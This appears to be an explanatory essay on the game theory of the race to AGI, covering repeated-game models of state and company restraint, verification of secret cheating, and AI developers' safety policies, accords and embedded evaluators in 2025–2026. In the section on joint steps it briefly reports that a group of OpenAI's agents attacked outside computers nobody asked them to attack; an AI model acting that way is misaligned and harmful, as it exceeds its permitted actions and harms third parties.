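In the earlier games, players who survived a very large round could still lose something afterwards, but the winner of a decisive round no longer needs the other player's cooperation or fears punishment. The race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, may include such a round.

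### When any round could be the last

Suppose each round has a chance h of being the last, in addition to any risk that δ already includes. Players then weight the next round by δ(1−h) instead of δ, and the earlier conditions for cooperation apply with that smaller number.

With exponential stakes, g = 1 and δ = 0.95, players who must cooperate fully or not at all can cooperate at stakes up to 19 if h is zero. This limit falls to 5.8 when h is 0.1 and to about 2.5 when h is 0.18. Once h passes about 0.19, δ(1−h) drops below 0.77, the minimum needed for cooperation, and these players cannot cooperate at all, although the game would still last about five rounds on average. Players who can cooperate partially can sustain some cooperation until h reaches about 0.47.

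These figures assume that nobody can tell which round will be the last. If players can recognise it, they have no reason to cooperate in it. Suppose ordinary rounds have a stake of 1, the last round has a stake of 50, and h is 0.1. If players learn only after acting that a round was the last, they can cooperate throughout, because the average stake again cancels out of the condition for cooperation. The relationship is then worth 40.7 to each player. If they recognise the last round in advance, both defect in it, and the relationship is worth only 6.2.

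Early warnings can do more damage. Suppose that after a warning sign, each round has a 50% chance of being the last. With equal stakes, δ(1−h) is then 0.475, too low for any cooperation. If the warning comes at random, with a 10% chance per round, the players can still cooperate until it appears. But if they know its date in advance, they have no future cooperation to lose by defecting in the round before it, and cooperation unravels back to the first round.

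### Two countries racing to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. One country builds AGI first and gets a payoff of A, while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with a probability x below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

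With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the payoffs to one country are:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 4 − c |
| Accelerate | 8 − c | 6 − c |

If c is below 2, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both would prefer the baseline, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

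If c is higher than that, it is a coordination game, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is, because a country whose rival is accelerating bears c whether or not it accelerates too.

In the repeated version, AGI arrives with a fixed probability in each round, and until then the countries earn interim returns from lesser AI. Abraham and colleagues work out when a grim trigger keeps both at the baseline. Leaving out the interim returns and writing h for the chance of arrival, their condition becomes

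c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B).

With c = 1 in the example, the single game is a prisoner's dilemma, but the grim trigger sustains cooperation as long as h is below 0.5. A country that accelerates improves its odds only if AGI arrives in that round. It also starts a race that lasts until AGI arrives, so both countries are certain to incur c. This threat deters defection even though the game will end, because the punishment exposes the defector to the catastrophe.

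If the countries could see that AGI was about to arrive, they would be back in the single game, and both would accelerate. They would then incur c regardless of how they had behaved before, so only the interim returns could deter earlier defections.

The model assumes that accelerating does not bring AGI any sooner, which leaves out one reason to race. It also assumes that two accelerating countries create no more danger than one, which leaves out one reason to hold back.

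### Cheating in secret

A grim trigger also requires each country to notice when the other accelerates. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Sytsma and Moon, 2026) builds a two-stage model of rival states around this problem. In the first stage, each state decides how much more closely to supervise its AI companies than it would for domestic reasons alone. In the second, the states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, each choosing in every period whether to comply, race openly or defect covertly.

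The stages are linked because a state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying. Whether restraint is feasible depends on the state that has more to lose from transparency. Even if both states prefer restraint, it can fail because one doubts the other will make its actions verifiable.

Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, since a defector shares the risk it creates. But Sytsma and Moon find that a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first can be deterred only if its cheating can be detected, and that verification becomes less effective as AGI appears imminent. For example, suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering a secret breach in each round, and that if they miss it, AGI arrives with probability h before the next inspection. They discover the breach before AGI arrives in 96% of cases when h is 0.01, in 56% when h is 0.2,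 and in 33% when h is 0.5. When arrival is near, the other state also has fewer rounds left to punish a breach that inspectors do discover.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) measures this time in months. Two countries agree to pause AI development, and either can secretly resume. In the worked example, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly resumes gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, but if the rival discovers it in time, both race and get 1. Compared with pausing, secretly resuming therefore gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it fails, so a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it.

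The time available to detect a breakout shrinks during the pause. At the start, a follower that broke out would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Because both countries keep adding computing power, a follower that broke out after two years of perfect compliance would need only 5.7 months. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and eventually it costs more than the agreement is worth.

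With Gan's illustrative numbers, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. The agreement could not then start at the original monitoring cost. The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose rather than estimated. But as long as computing power grows and the other terms stay fixed, an agreement that works at the start will eventually stop working, even if nobody cheats.

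Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, is less hopeful about repetition. In a single round between the United States and China, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the rivalry more intense. Conditions for cooperation could appear only once the model includes risks such as misuse and misalignment, which accumulate over time.

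This is consistent with Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, which also relies on a shared danger when there are no interim returns. A threat to end cooperation does little to deter a player who expects to gain a decisive weapon first.

### Paying a rival in technology

A leading state could also pay its rival to stay out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stafford and Trager (2022) explain why paying in money may fail. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can keep the money and resume racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be too far ahead for the laggard to catch up and will then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and will refuse the deal.

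In their model, two states build up knowledge through research with partly random results. Some discoveries harm both states. Reaching transformative AI first brings a large benefit, and coming second brings a loss. In each period the leader can share some of its discoveries with the laggard, which in return agrees not to pursue certain technologies.

The shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Both sides can therefore punish a breach, which they could not do under a cash deal. Stafford and Trager show that such a bargain can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

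When the rewards of winning are high, the leader and the laggard can reach a deal only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The leader does not need a deal if it is too far ahead, and the laggard presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up if it is close behind. When ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, by contrast, a laggard far enough behind can be persuaded not to compete.

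Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though Stafford and Trager acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also played a part.

### Races between companies

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever.

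Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10%, while safety research moves half as fast. Profits then grow by about 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both keep pace with safety. Assume the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. The outcome depends on that risk:

| Yearly risk of disaster when ahead of safety | Outcome |
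|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both firms prefer a race to joint restraint, so no threat can sustain restraint |
| 5% to 10% | Racing and restraint are both equilibria, and a grim trigger can sustain restraint |
| Above 10% | Restraint is an equilibrium, but racing at every opportunity is not |

In the middle range, each firm keeps pace with safety until one breaks the agreement, after which both race forever. The threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. In the top range, a firm can keep pace with safety without this threat, whatever its rival has done, because getting ahead of safety would risk too much of its own profit.

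Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range, since a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out. According to Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with a disaster risk of 7.5% and a discount rate of 20% a year, the firms can sustain restraint only if each learns of the other's progress within about 4.3 years. If growth, risk and discounting were all ten times as fast, that limit would fall to about five months.

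In the evolutionary models of The Anh Han and colleagues, teams copy whichever strategy has earned more. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) restates the group's original model and adds commitments to it. Each team either follows safety precautions throughout the race or ignores them. Precautions cost money, and a team that ignores them develops s times as fast. The first team to finish wins a large prize, which is shared if teams tie. With probability r, an unsafe winner has a disaster and loses everything, but the other team is not harmed.

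When the prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, two thresholds for r matter. If r is below 1 − 1/s, the teams are collectively better off racing unsafely, because the extra speed is worth more than the risk. If r is above 1 − 1/(3s), they learn to be safe without any penalty for being unsafe. The 3 appears because a team that faces safe and unsafe rivals equally often wins three times as much by being unsafe as by being safe, since it takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one.

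With s = 1.5, there is a dilemma only when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Penalising every unsafe team would therefore also discourage risk-taking at lower risks, where the teams gain from it. Han and colleagues instead let teams commit to safety voluntarily, and penalise only those that break the commitment. The penalty takes effect during the race by slowing the offender down, which reduces its chance of winning, but someone has to notice the violation in time. These payoffs don't include harm to people outside the race.

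Two later papers assign numbers to a similar race between companies. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe company advances 1.5 steps per round instead of 1, and only the company that wins the prize of 100 faces the accumulated risk of a setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) notes that a single round of such a race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because both companies prefer the outcome where both are unsafe, which earns them 2 each, to the one where both are safe, which earns them 1 each. But over the whole race, mutual safety gives a higher payoff once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%.

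The models differ in who takes part and who would suffer from a disaster:

| Model | Players | Who suffers | What can sustain restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries | Both | Threat of a permanent race |
| Sytsma and Moon | Two states | Both | Detection, domestic oversight and consequences after arrival |
| Gan | Two countries | Both | Discovering a breakout in time to respond |
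| Root | United States and China | Both | Accumulating shared risks |
| Stafford and Trager | Leading and lagging state | Both | Sharing technology |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Both | Grim trigger, or self-interest at high risk |
| Han and colleagues | Companies or teams | Unsafe winner | Penalties for broken commitments |

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Some writers think threats aren't needed to stop a dangerous race, because nobody would want to win it. Others think the race would continue even if the danger were certain.

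*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that states face a prisoner's dilemma. It models a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down alone becomes less secure. The formula leaves out the danger of misaligned AI because, the paper argues, states value relative capability over absolute safety, since domination by a rival is an immediate threat and misalignment is a future one.

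Adding the danger to the payoffs may not be enough to prevent a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that hurts all players alike cancels out of each player's decision about whether to deploy AGI first. The players can therefore end up in a "suicide region", where they race even though the expected result is negative.

Whether the loss from a catastrophe affects a player's choice depends on what the player expects to happen if it holds back. In Abraham and colleagues' table, this loss, c, appears in both of a country's payoffs when its rival accelerates, so it makes no difference to the choice. When the rival keeps to the baseline, c appears only if the country accelerates, so a large enough c makes holding back the better choice. The prospect of a shared catastrophe can therefore stabilise an existing agreement, but it gives neither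 country a reason to stop racing while its rival continues.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, describes this situation as a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does. Let W be the value of winning with a safe AI, D the harm if the winner loses control of its AI, and q the probability of that happening. If neither side builds the AI, both get 0. A side that builds it alone expects (1−q)W − qD, which is less than 0 when

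q > W/(W + D).

If the probability of losing control is high enough, neither side wants to break a mutual pause, even if doing so would go unpunished. The threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models states. The game they play depends on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be and how far apart the rivals are. If both think it would be very bad, each pauses whatever the other does. If they think it would be less bad, each may want to pause only if the other does, or both may race, especially when they are nearly level. In a fourth case, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

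Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They argue that rising public and expert concern makes a voluntary moratorium more likely, but concede that the conditions for one currently appear limited. A government may weigh the danger differently from the public, so polls are only indirect evidence of its view.

### What each side must believe

Even in a stag hunt, holding back is the better choice only if a side is confident enough that its rival will do the same. Suppose losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a rival's victory is as bad as one's own is good. If q is 20%, a side must be at least 44% sure that its rival will hold back. If q is 12%, just above the threshold, it must be at least 81% sure.

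The harm from losing the race doesn't change the threshold for q, because a side that breaks a mutual pause alone does not expect to lose. But it does change how much each side must trust the other in order to pause. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence at a q of 20% rises from 44% to 62%. Fear of a rival's victory can therefore start a race even between two sides that would each keep to a pause if they trusted the other to do the same.

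The more optimistic side decides the outcome. If one government thinks q is only 5%, it will build the AI whatever its rival does, and a more cautious rival that expects this does better by racing too. For both to hold back, each must believe that an unsafe race would probably destroy the winner, and be convinced that the other believes this and will act on it.

The stag hunt argument depends on how decision-makers value victory. Commenters on the post objected that leaders who hope AI will cure ageing may value winning very highly, which raises the threshold. They also noted that leaders may find a rival's victory tolerable if the rival shares many of their values, which lowers the trust needed.

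A very dangerous race can also weaken the threat of punishment. When Gan assumes a much riskier race, one that ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather keep pausing than respond to the follower's breakout. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, so the leader's threat becomes credible after about six months. The agreement then works for only about four months before the follower's catch-up time becomes too short.

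In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same danger supports restraint, because disaster threatens a lone racer as much as it threatens two. In Gan's model, one country racing alone can be less dangerous than both racing. Whether high risk supports restraint therefore depends on how dangerous it is to race alone, which can't be determined from either model.

### Does arrival end the game?

All this assumes that AGI gives the winner a decisive advantage. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, the loser could still threaten the winner, and the game would continue.

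Whether an economic lead would be decisive is also an open question. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early leads that reinforce themselves from leads that fade as rivals invest and imitate. A fading lead would reduce A − B in Abraham and colleagues' model, making a prisoner's dilemma less likely, and would leave later rounds in which to punish a defector. But the players' choices depend on whether they expect the lead to be decisive, even if they turn out to be wrong.

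### Remedies that do not need later rounds

Sytsma and Moon conclude that when AGI is near, only instruments tied to outcomes after its arrival may still deter cheating. States would agree in advance that their conduct before AGI will affect what they receive afterwards. Sytsma and Moon recommend developing these instruments early, while states can still back them up with ordinary punishment.

The difficulty is making the winner comply. In the example with A = 10, B = 2 and c = 1, a country that accelerates alone expects 7 instead of 6. If it lost its share of the benefits whenever its rival won, it would expect 6.5, which is still more than 6. A penalty that applied only when it won would have to exceed 1.33 to deter acceleration, and someone would have to collect it from a country that now had AGI.

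*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes using windfall clauses to share the prize regardless of conduct. Under these clauses, developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous gains. In the same example, moving slightly more than 2 of the winner's 10 to the loser would be enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. Nobody would have to prove who cheated, but the winner would still have to keep its promise.

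Sabotage would avoid this problem because it happens before anyone wins. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threat doesn't depend on future cooperation, but rivals must notice the attempt in time, be able to stop it and be willing to risk a conflict. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Root's result suggests there is also a danger that the two sides will carry out sabotage, not just threaten it.

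Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, stress that verification only informs the parties about each other, while enforcement penalizes defection. Still, information can reduce the gain from defecting if the parties can act on it quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a defector struggles to build a large lead when both sides can abandon an agreement at short notice. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, proposes registering projects in advance, sharing technical infrastructure and automating the response to breaches, which would remove the temptation to tolerate them.

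Salizzoni and colleagues propose that players pay refundable deposits to an intermediary before the decisive round, so that nobody has to collect from the winner. In the example, a country that accelerates alone raises its expected payoff by 1, so a deposit worth more than 1 would deter it if the intermediary were certain to notice. But the deposit has to keep its value after AGI arrives, and the intermediary has to be able to withhold it from a country that may by then be strong enough to take it back.

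## Commitments between AI developers read as strategies

The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, have no intermediary to hold their deposits and rely mainly on published promises. Such a promise can work as a strategy in a repeated game if the other players know what counts as defection, who would notice it, what would follow and which defections they should excuse. Most promises so far leave at least one of these unspecified.

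### A pledge to pause, and what replaced it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

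Defecting meant going ahead without the safeguards. Anthropic tested its own models, so outsiders depended largely on the company and its staff to learn of a defection. There was no fixed penalty for defecting, but Williams and Freund note that the pledge made it more damaging to the company's reputation and might have prompted regulators to step in.

Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause. At first, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

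On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause. It still promises some things whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. More demanding measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, repeats that the company cannot commit to these measures on its own.

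Anthropic's main reason is the loss from cooperating alone, which is l in the prisoner's dilemma. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a higher level, because admitting it would trigger very costly measures or a pause.

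The new policy also changes who has to move first. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Two players who copy each other's moves will keep cooperating if both open with cooperation, but if both open with defection, they will never start cooperating, even if both would prefer to. If every developer took Anthropic's new approach to expensive safeguards, each could end up waiting for the others.

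Anthropic has made two promises that may help. It will try to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and it will make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards if they cost about the same. The second promise can raise standards without any agreement, but only where safeguards are cheap and the temptation to skip them is small. For expensive safeguards, one developer still has to go first, or all of them have to start together.

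### The charge of a broken promise

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional, and that it could have said so directly if its promise depended on what others did. Williams and Freund partly agree. They say that, despite the escape clause, Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and did not correct it, so some people now trust its new commitments less.

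Still, Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. If it had kept the pledge, it would eventually have had to pause and fall behind, or use the escape clause and argue that its own models added little to the danger, whether or not that was true. They think it was better to admit this and publish more about the risks. They also stress that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, though a company doesn't need a policy to do so.

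Anthropic did not defect under the terms of its own policy, because it had reserved the right to revise those terms and did so openly. According to the company, the situation it feared, in which others press ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. But other players act on what they believe a promise means. When a player withdraws a promise before the first high-stakes round, the others learn that the player would not keep it at stakes that high, much as they would if the player had broken it in that round. They learn this earlier, however, before they have relied on the promise when it mattered most.

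### What developers may do if a rival is less careful

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve companies' frameworks. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, with Anthropic's old policy included in both counts. The report also quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The companies write these frameworks themselves, so how strictly the frameworks bind them depends largely on the exceptions they include.

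OpenAI included such an exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

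This is a form of matching with a lower limit. Suppose one developer's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and another's rate 6. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the first could drop to just above 6, but the second could not drop at all, because no rival is less careful. If a third developer with no such rule enters at 2, both could drop to just above 2. Developers that follow the rule therefore cannot drop below the least careful among them unless a developer outside the rule is less careful still. The requirement not to add meaningful risk should slow the decline. But if developers consider a 5% increase too small to matter, fifteen releases that each add 5% to the existing risk would more than double it.

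In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote more loosely that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Because it defined no trigger, the company could opt out at almost any time without breaking its commitment.

Some developers' definitions of danger contain an exception. Meta bases its thresholds on how far its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a natural reading, once a rival has released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's own model no longer enables the catastrophe uniquely, so Meta would not need to invoke a separate exception. Other companies compare their models with a fixed baseline, which a rival's release cannot change. For its "high" level of biological and chemical risk, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models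 of 2023 as an example, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI.

The exceptions in these clauses depend on what a rival does. No developer quoted here names a commercial loss above which it may drop its safeguards, so none of the clauses is an upper cutoff. Anthropic's original emergency clause came closest, because it applied only in extreme circumstances. Anthropic's 2024 clause and OpenAI's clause are conditional matching. Anthropic's present treatment of the industry-wide recommendations combines a free exit with an offer to match.

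### Joint steps in 2026

In August 2026, leading AI companies met US officials at the White House. The meeting resulted in a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had attacked outside computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress,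 and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators access.

According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns the AI company xAI) and Google DeepMind agreed that progress should slow. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed efforts to make the proposals "more than just talk". Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the appeal a "Cold War playbook".

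On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to monitor them, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems.

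PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audit results. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The blog AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* objects that every frontier developer already had such controls. If so, no signatory is tempted to break the accord, and the signatories can learn little from each other's compliance about how any of them would behave when restraint required a sacrifice. The accord's regular meetings could still help the companies agree on what safe practice means.

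The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that it set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Because each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate, it is hard for others to see whether one has broken that promise.

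*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, makes Amodei's proposals more specific. Amodei now wants a law that would let regulators block dangerous models and make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

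The delay is a limited cooperative move that rivals can observe. Anthropic did not make the delay depend on their response, so it risks little if they ignore it but also gives them no particular reason to follow. Some critics want much more than delays. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

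| Commitment | What counts as defection | Who can see it | What follows | What is excused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Going ahead without the required safeguards | Mainly Anthropic and its staff | Loss of reputation | At first an extreme emergency, later a rival without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy since then | Weakening existing protections or failing to report risks | Readers of its reports, and in some cases outside reviewers | Loss of reputation | Falling short of the industry-wide recommendations |
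| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | Releasing a highly capable model without sufficient safeguards | Mainly OpenAI and its staff | Loss of reputation | Matching a less careful rival, while staying safer than it |
| White House accord | Lacking the agreed controls or audits | Auditors and board committees | No penalty | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using a new frontier model too early to build the next | Staff and embedded evaluators | Loss of reputation | Anthropic can end the experiment |

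### Evaluators as monitors

Developers can hardly punish a defection they cannot see. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, notes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It also notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which other states could not detect from a distance. A similarly limited agreement between developers would cover released models but not the internal work that worries Amodei most.

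Embedded evaluators could make that internal work visible. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the arrangements but says that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

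Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. Evaluators can report a breach but cannot impose consequences for it. Their independence is also disputed. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, points to funding and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and says that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

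Even without penalties, evaluators could reduce the danger of false alarms. A developer that hears a rumour about a rival's secret training run may speed up in response, and the rival may then do the same. Since METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could in principle confirm to each that the other is keeping a promise, without revealing how the other's models work. The published arrangements do not commit METR to do this, and a redaction could remove the fact that the other company needs.

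### Who can punish a developer

The obvious punishment for a developer that drops its safeguards is for the others to drop theirs. This threat can deter a company that values joint restraint, as models of the race to advanced AI assume. But carrying it out endangers the punishers too, along with billions of people who had no part in the defection, so a developer that cares about safety may not want to do it. The threat also does little to deter a developer that never wanted to slow down, which may even welcome a rival's pause as a chance to catch up.

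Farrell and Maskin's penance, in which the offender cooperates while the victim profits, has no obvious equivalent among AI developers. An offender could stop training for a few months and let the others move ahead. The others would gladly accept this, but nobody can currently make the offender stop, so developers depend on outsiders to punish defections.

Amodei, who puts a lot of weight on recruits, asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise the practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression. Even if the effect is real, it mostly rewards practices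 that outsiders have heard of, so it is weakest against secret defections.

Investors and customers don't seem to have punished Anthropic much for withdrawing its pledge. Seven months later, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) noted that the company was beating OpenAI, had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nobody knows how well it would have done if it had kept the pledge. Investors don't seem to have punished restraint either. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to Parekh. One day's trading proves little, but it casts some doubt on the claim that shareholders won't tolerate any slowdown.

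Regulators can impose larger penalties in principle. To deter a breach, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed what the developer gains. If a developer gains $100 million by releasing a model early and has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than $200 million. Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is what Anthropic spends on Accenture every two days at the price reported in The American Conservative.

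The law also may not cover the most important promises. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily break the law.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies contain their AI agents and disclose incidents, according to AI Central. Courts can also make developers pay for harm caused by carelessness, and Amodei opposes any law that would weaken this liability. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability is least effective at deterring the largest catastrophes.

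### What antitrust law allows

Competition law limits what developers can promise one another. In the United States, a company can legally slow down on its own, but an agreement between competitors to do so together may be illegal because it resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict output. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says companies can start without waiting for an antitrust exemption.

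Altman and Amodei may have different kinds of coordination in mind. Altman was writing about shared standards for monitoring and safety, which companies can often develop openly without limiting how much each produces. Amodei also wants limits on the rate of progress, which come much closer to what antitrust law is meant to prevent. The law can also make it harder to punish a developer that breaks an agreement, because a joint refusal by several others to do business with it might itself be illegal.

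Critics defend these restrictions. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would create a cartel and burden new companies with rules that only large ones can afford to follow. The theory supports part of this concern. Bendor and colleagues found that the bonds that help a team cooperate can also help its members collude, and developers that meet regularly to discuss safety could use the same trust to keep prices high. A narrow exemption that required officials to attend the meetings and the agreements to be made public would reduce that danger but not remove it.

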